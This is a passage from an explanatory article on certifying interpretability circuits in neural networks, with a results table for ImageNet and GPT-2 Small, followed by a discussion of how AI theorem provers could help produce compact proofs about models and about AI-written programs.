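With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and the paper reports guarantees for up to 59 changes, all with 99.9% confidence.

This calculation shows only that each component keeps its majority after such changes, although the paper states that the certified circuit stays exactly the same. For example, if the underlying method drops a component whenever one unusual photograph is among the examples, adding that photograph would reduce the component's share from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so running the procedure again would leave the component out.

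Unlike the verifier, this approach works on large networks, because it treats both the network and the circuit-finding method as black boxes. With stored intermediate results, the 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one. The team tested it on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Share of network kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified |
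|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with the network ResNet-101 | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| GPT-2 Small, identifying who receives an object | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, a harder version of the same task | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing a later year | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The team tests each ImageNet circuit only on photographs of the class it is for, so the circuits' scores, though higher than the full network's 78%, don't show that they would make good classifiers. A circuit for crocodiles that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. The scores show only that the circuits contain enough to recognize their own class.

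Neither certificate bounds the accuracy of a whole model. Agreement between a circuit and a network doesn't show that either is right, since both could make the same mistakes. The agreement also covers only small neighbourhoods of selected images. If Hadad and colleagues could extend it to every input, and calculating the circuit's accuracy took little compute, the two results together would be a compact proof. That is far off, since the method already takes up to 50 minutes for one circuit in a small network.

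Stability is less closely tied to accuracy, since a method that ignored the examples and always returned the same useless circuit would be perfectly stable. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy figures from Anani and colleagues, which come from ordinary tests on sample inputs. Both kinds of certificate make an explanation more trustworthy in one respect, but a proof about the model would still need to connect the explanation to the right answers.

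### What AI provers change

In early 2025, Gross told Filan that the best language models were already good enough to write routine proofs about software, and that most of the remaining work was engineering. AI systems can now find hard proofs and put them into machine-checkable form within days, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

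An AI system could do much of the labour that has limited compact proofs. It could write Q in a proof assistant, add the missing limits on rounding errors and try thousands of variations on tricks like mean+diff. It might also find structure that people have overlooked, such as in the OV circuit of the largest-number network. None of this work counts toward a proof's length, so the AI system could find shorter proofs wherever they exist.

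Even a very intelligent prover can't shorten a proof that has no shorter form. Suppose a network has memorized the phone numbers of a million people, and the numbers follow no pattern. Any proof that the network gets them all right has to take account of each number. Language models store a great many facts, and some of these are probably just as arbitrary. A proof that a model gets those facts right could still be much shorter than brute force, which uses all the relevant weights for every fact, but its length would still depend on the number of facts.

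Unexplained noise is a harder case because nobody knows which kinds have a short proof. A strong prover could help settle this. If it quickly found good bounds where people had failed, they would have failed because they lacked understanding, as the crosscoder team believes. If a long search found nothing, that would support the Alignment Research Center's view, although it wouldn't prove that no short proof exists.

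People might not understand a proof that an AI system found. Gross answered that a short proof would at least show that a short explanation exists, which is often in doubt now. The remaining task would be to translate it into terms people can follow. He suggested separating the part of the proof about the idealized model, which contains the ideas, from the part that matches that model to the real network.

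AI provers may be more useful for proving things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. Gross told Filan that this approach usually makes more sense where people need guarantees. People could have a language model write an ordinary program to control something critical, rather than control it directly, and then prove that the program is safe. Such proofs are long but mostly routine. Gross estimates that they have traditionally taken 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program itself. For the Linux operating system, which has 30 million lines, that would be between 300 million and 3 billion lines. An AI system might be able to write that much, though no human team could.

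Filan doubted that ordinary programs could always replace neural networks. He noted that aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have controllers, apparently because people do parts of these jobs better than any program that could be verified. The best system for a critical task might likewise contain a large network that nobody can prove much about. Gross accepted that this was plausible. In that case, he would simplify the network, learn how it works and have an AI system write a new program on the same principles that is easier to prove things about, rather than try to prove anything about the original network.
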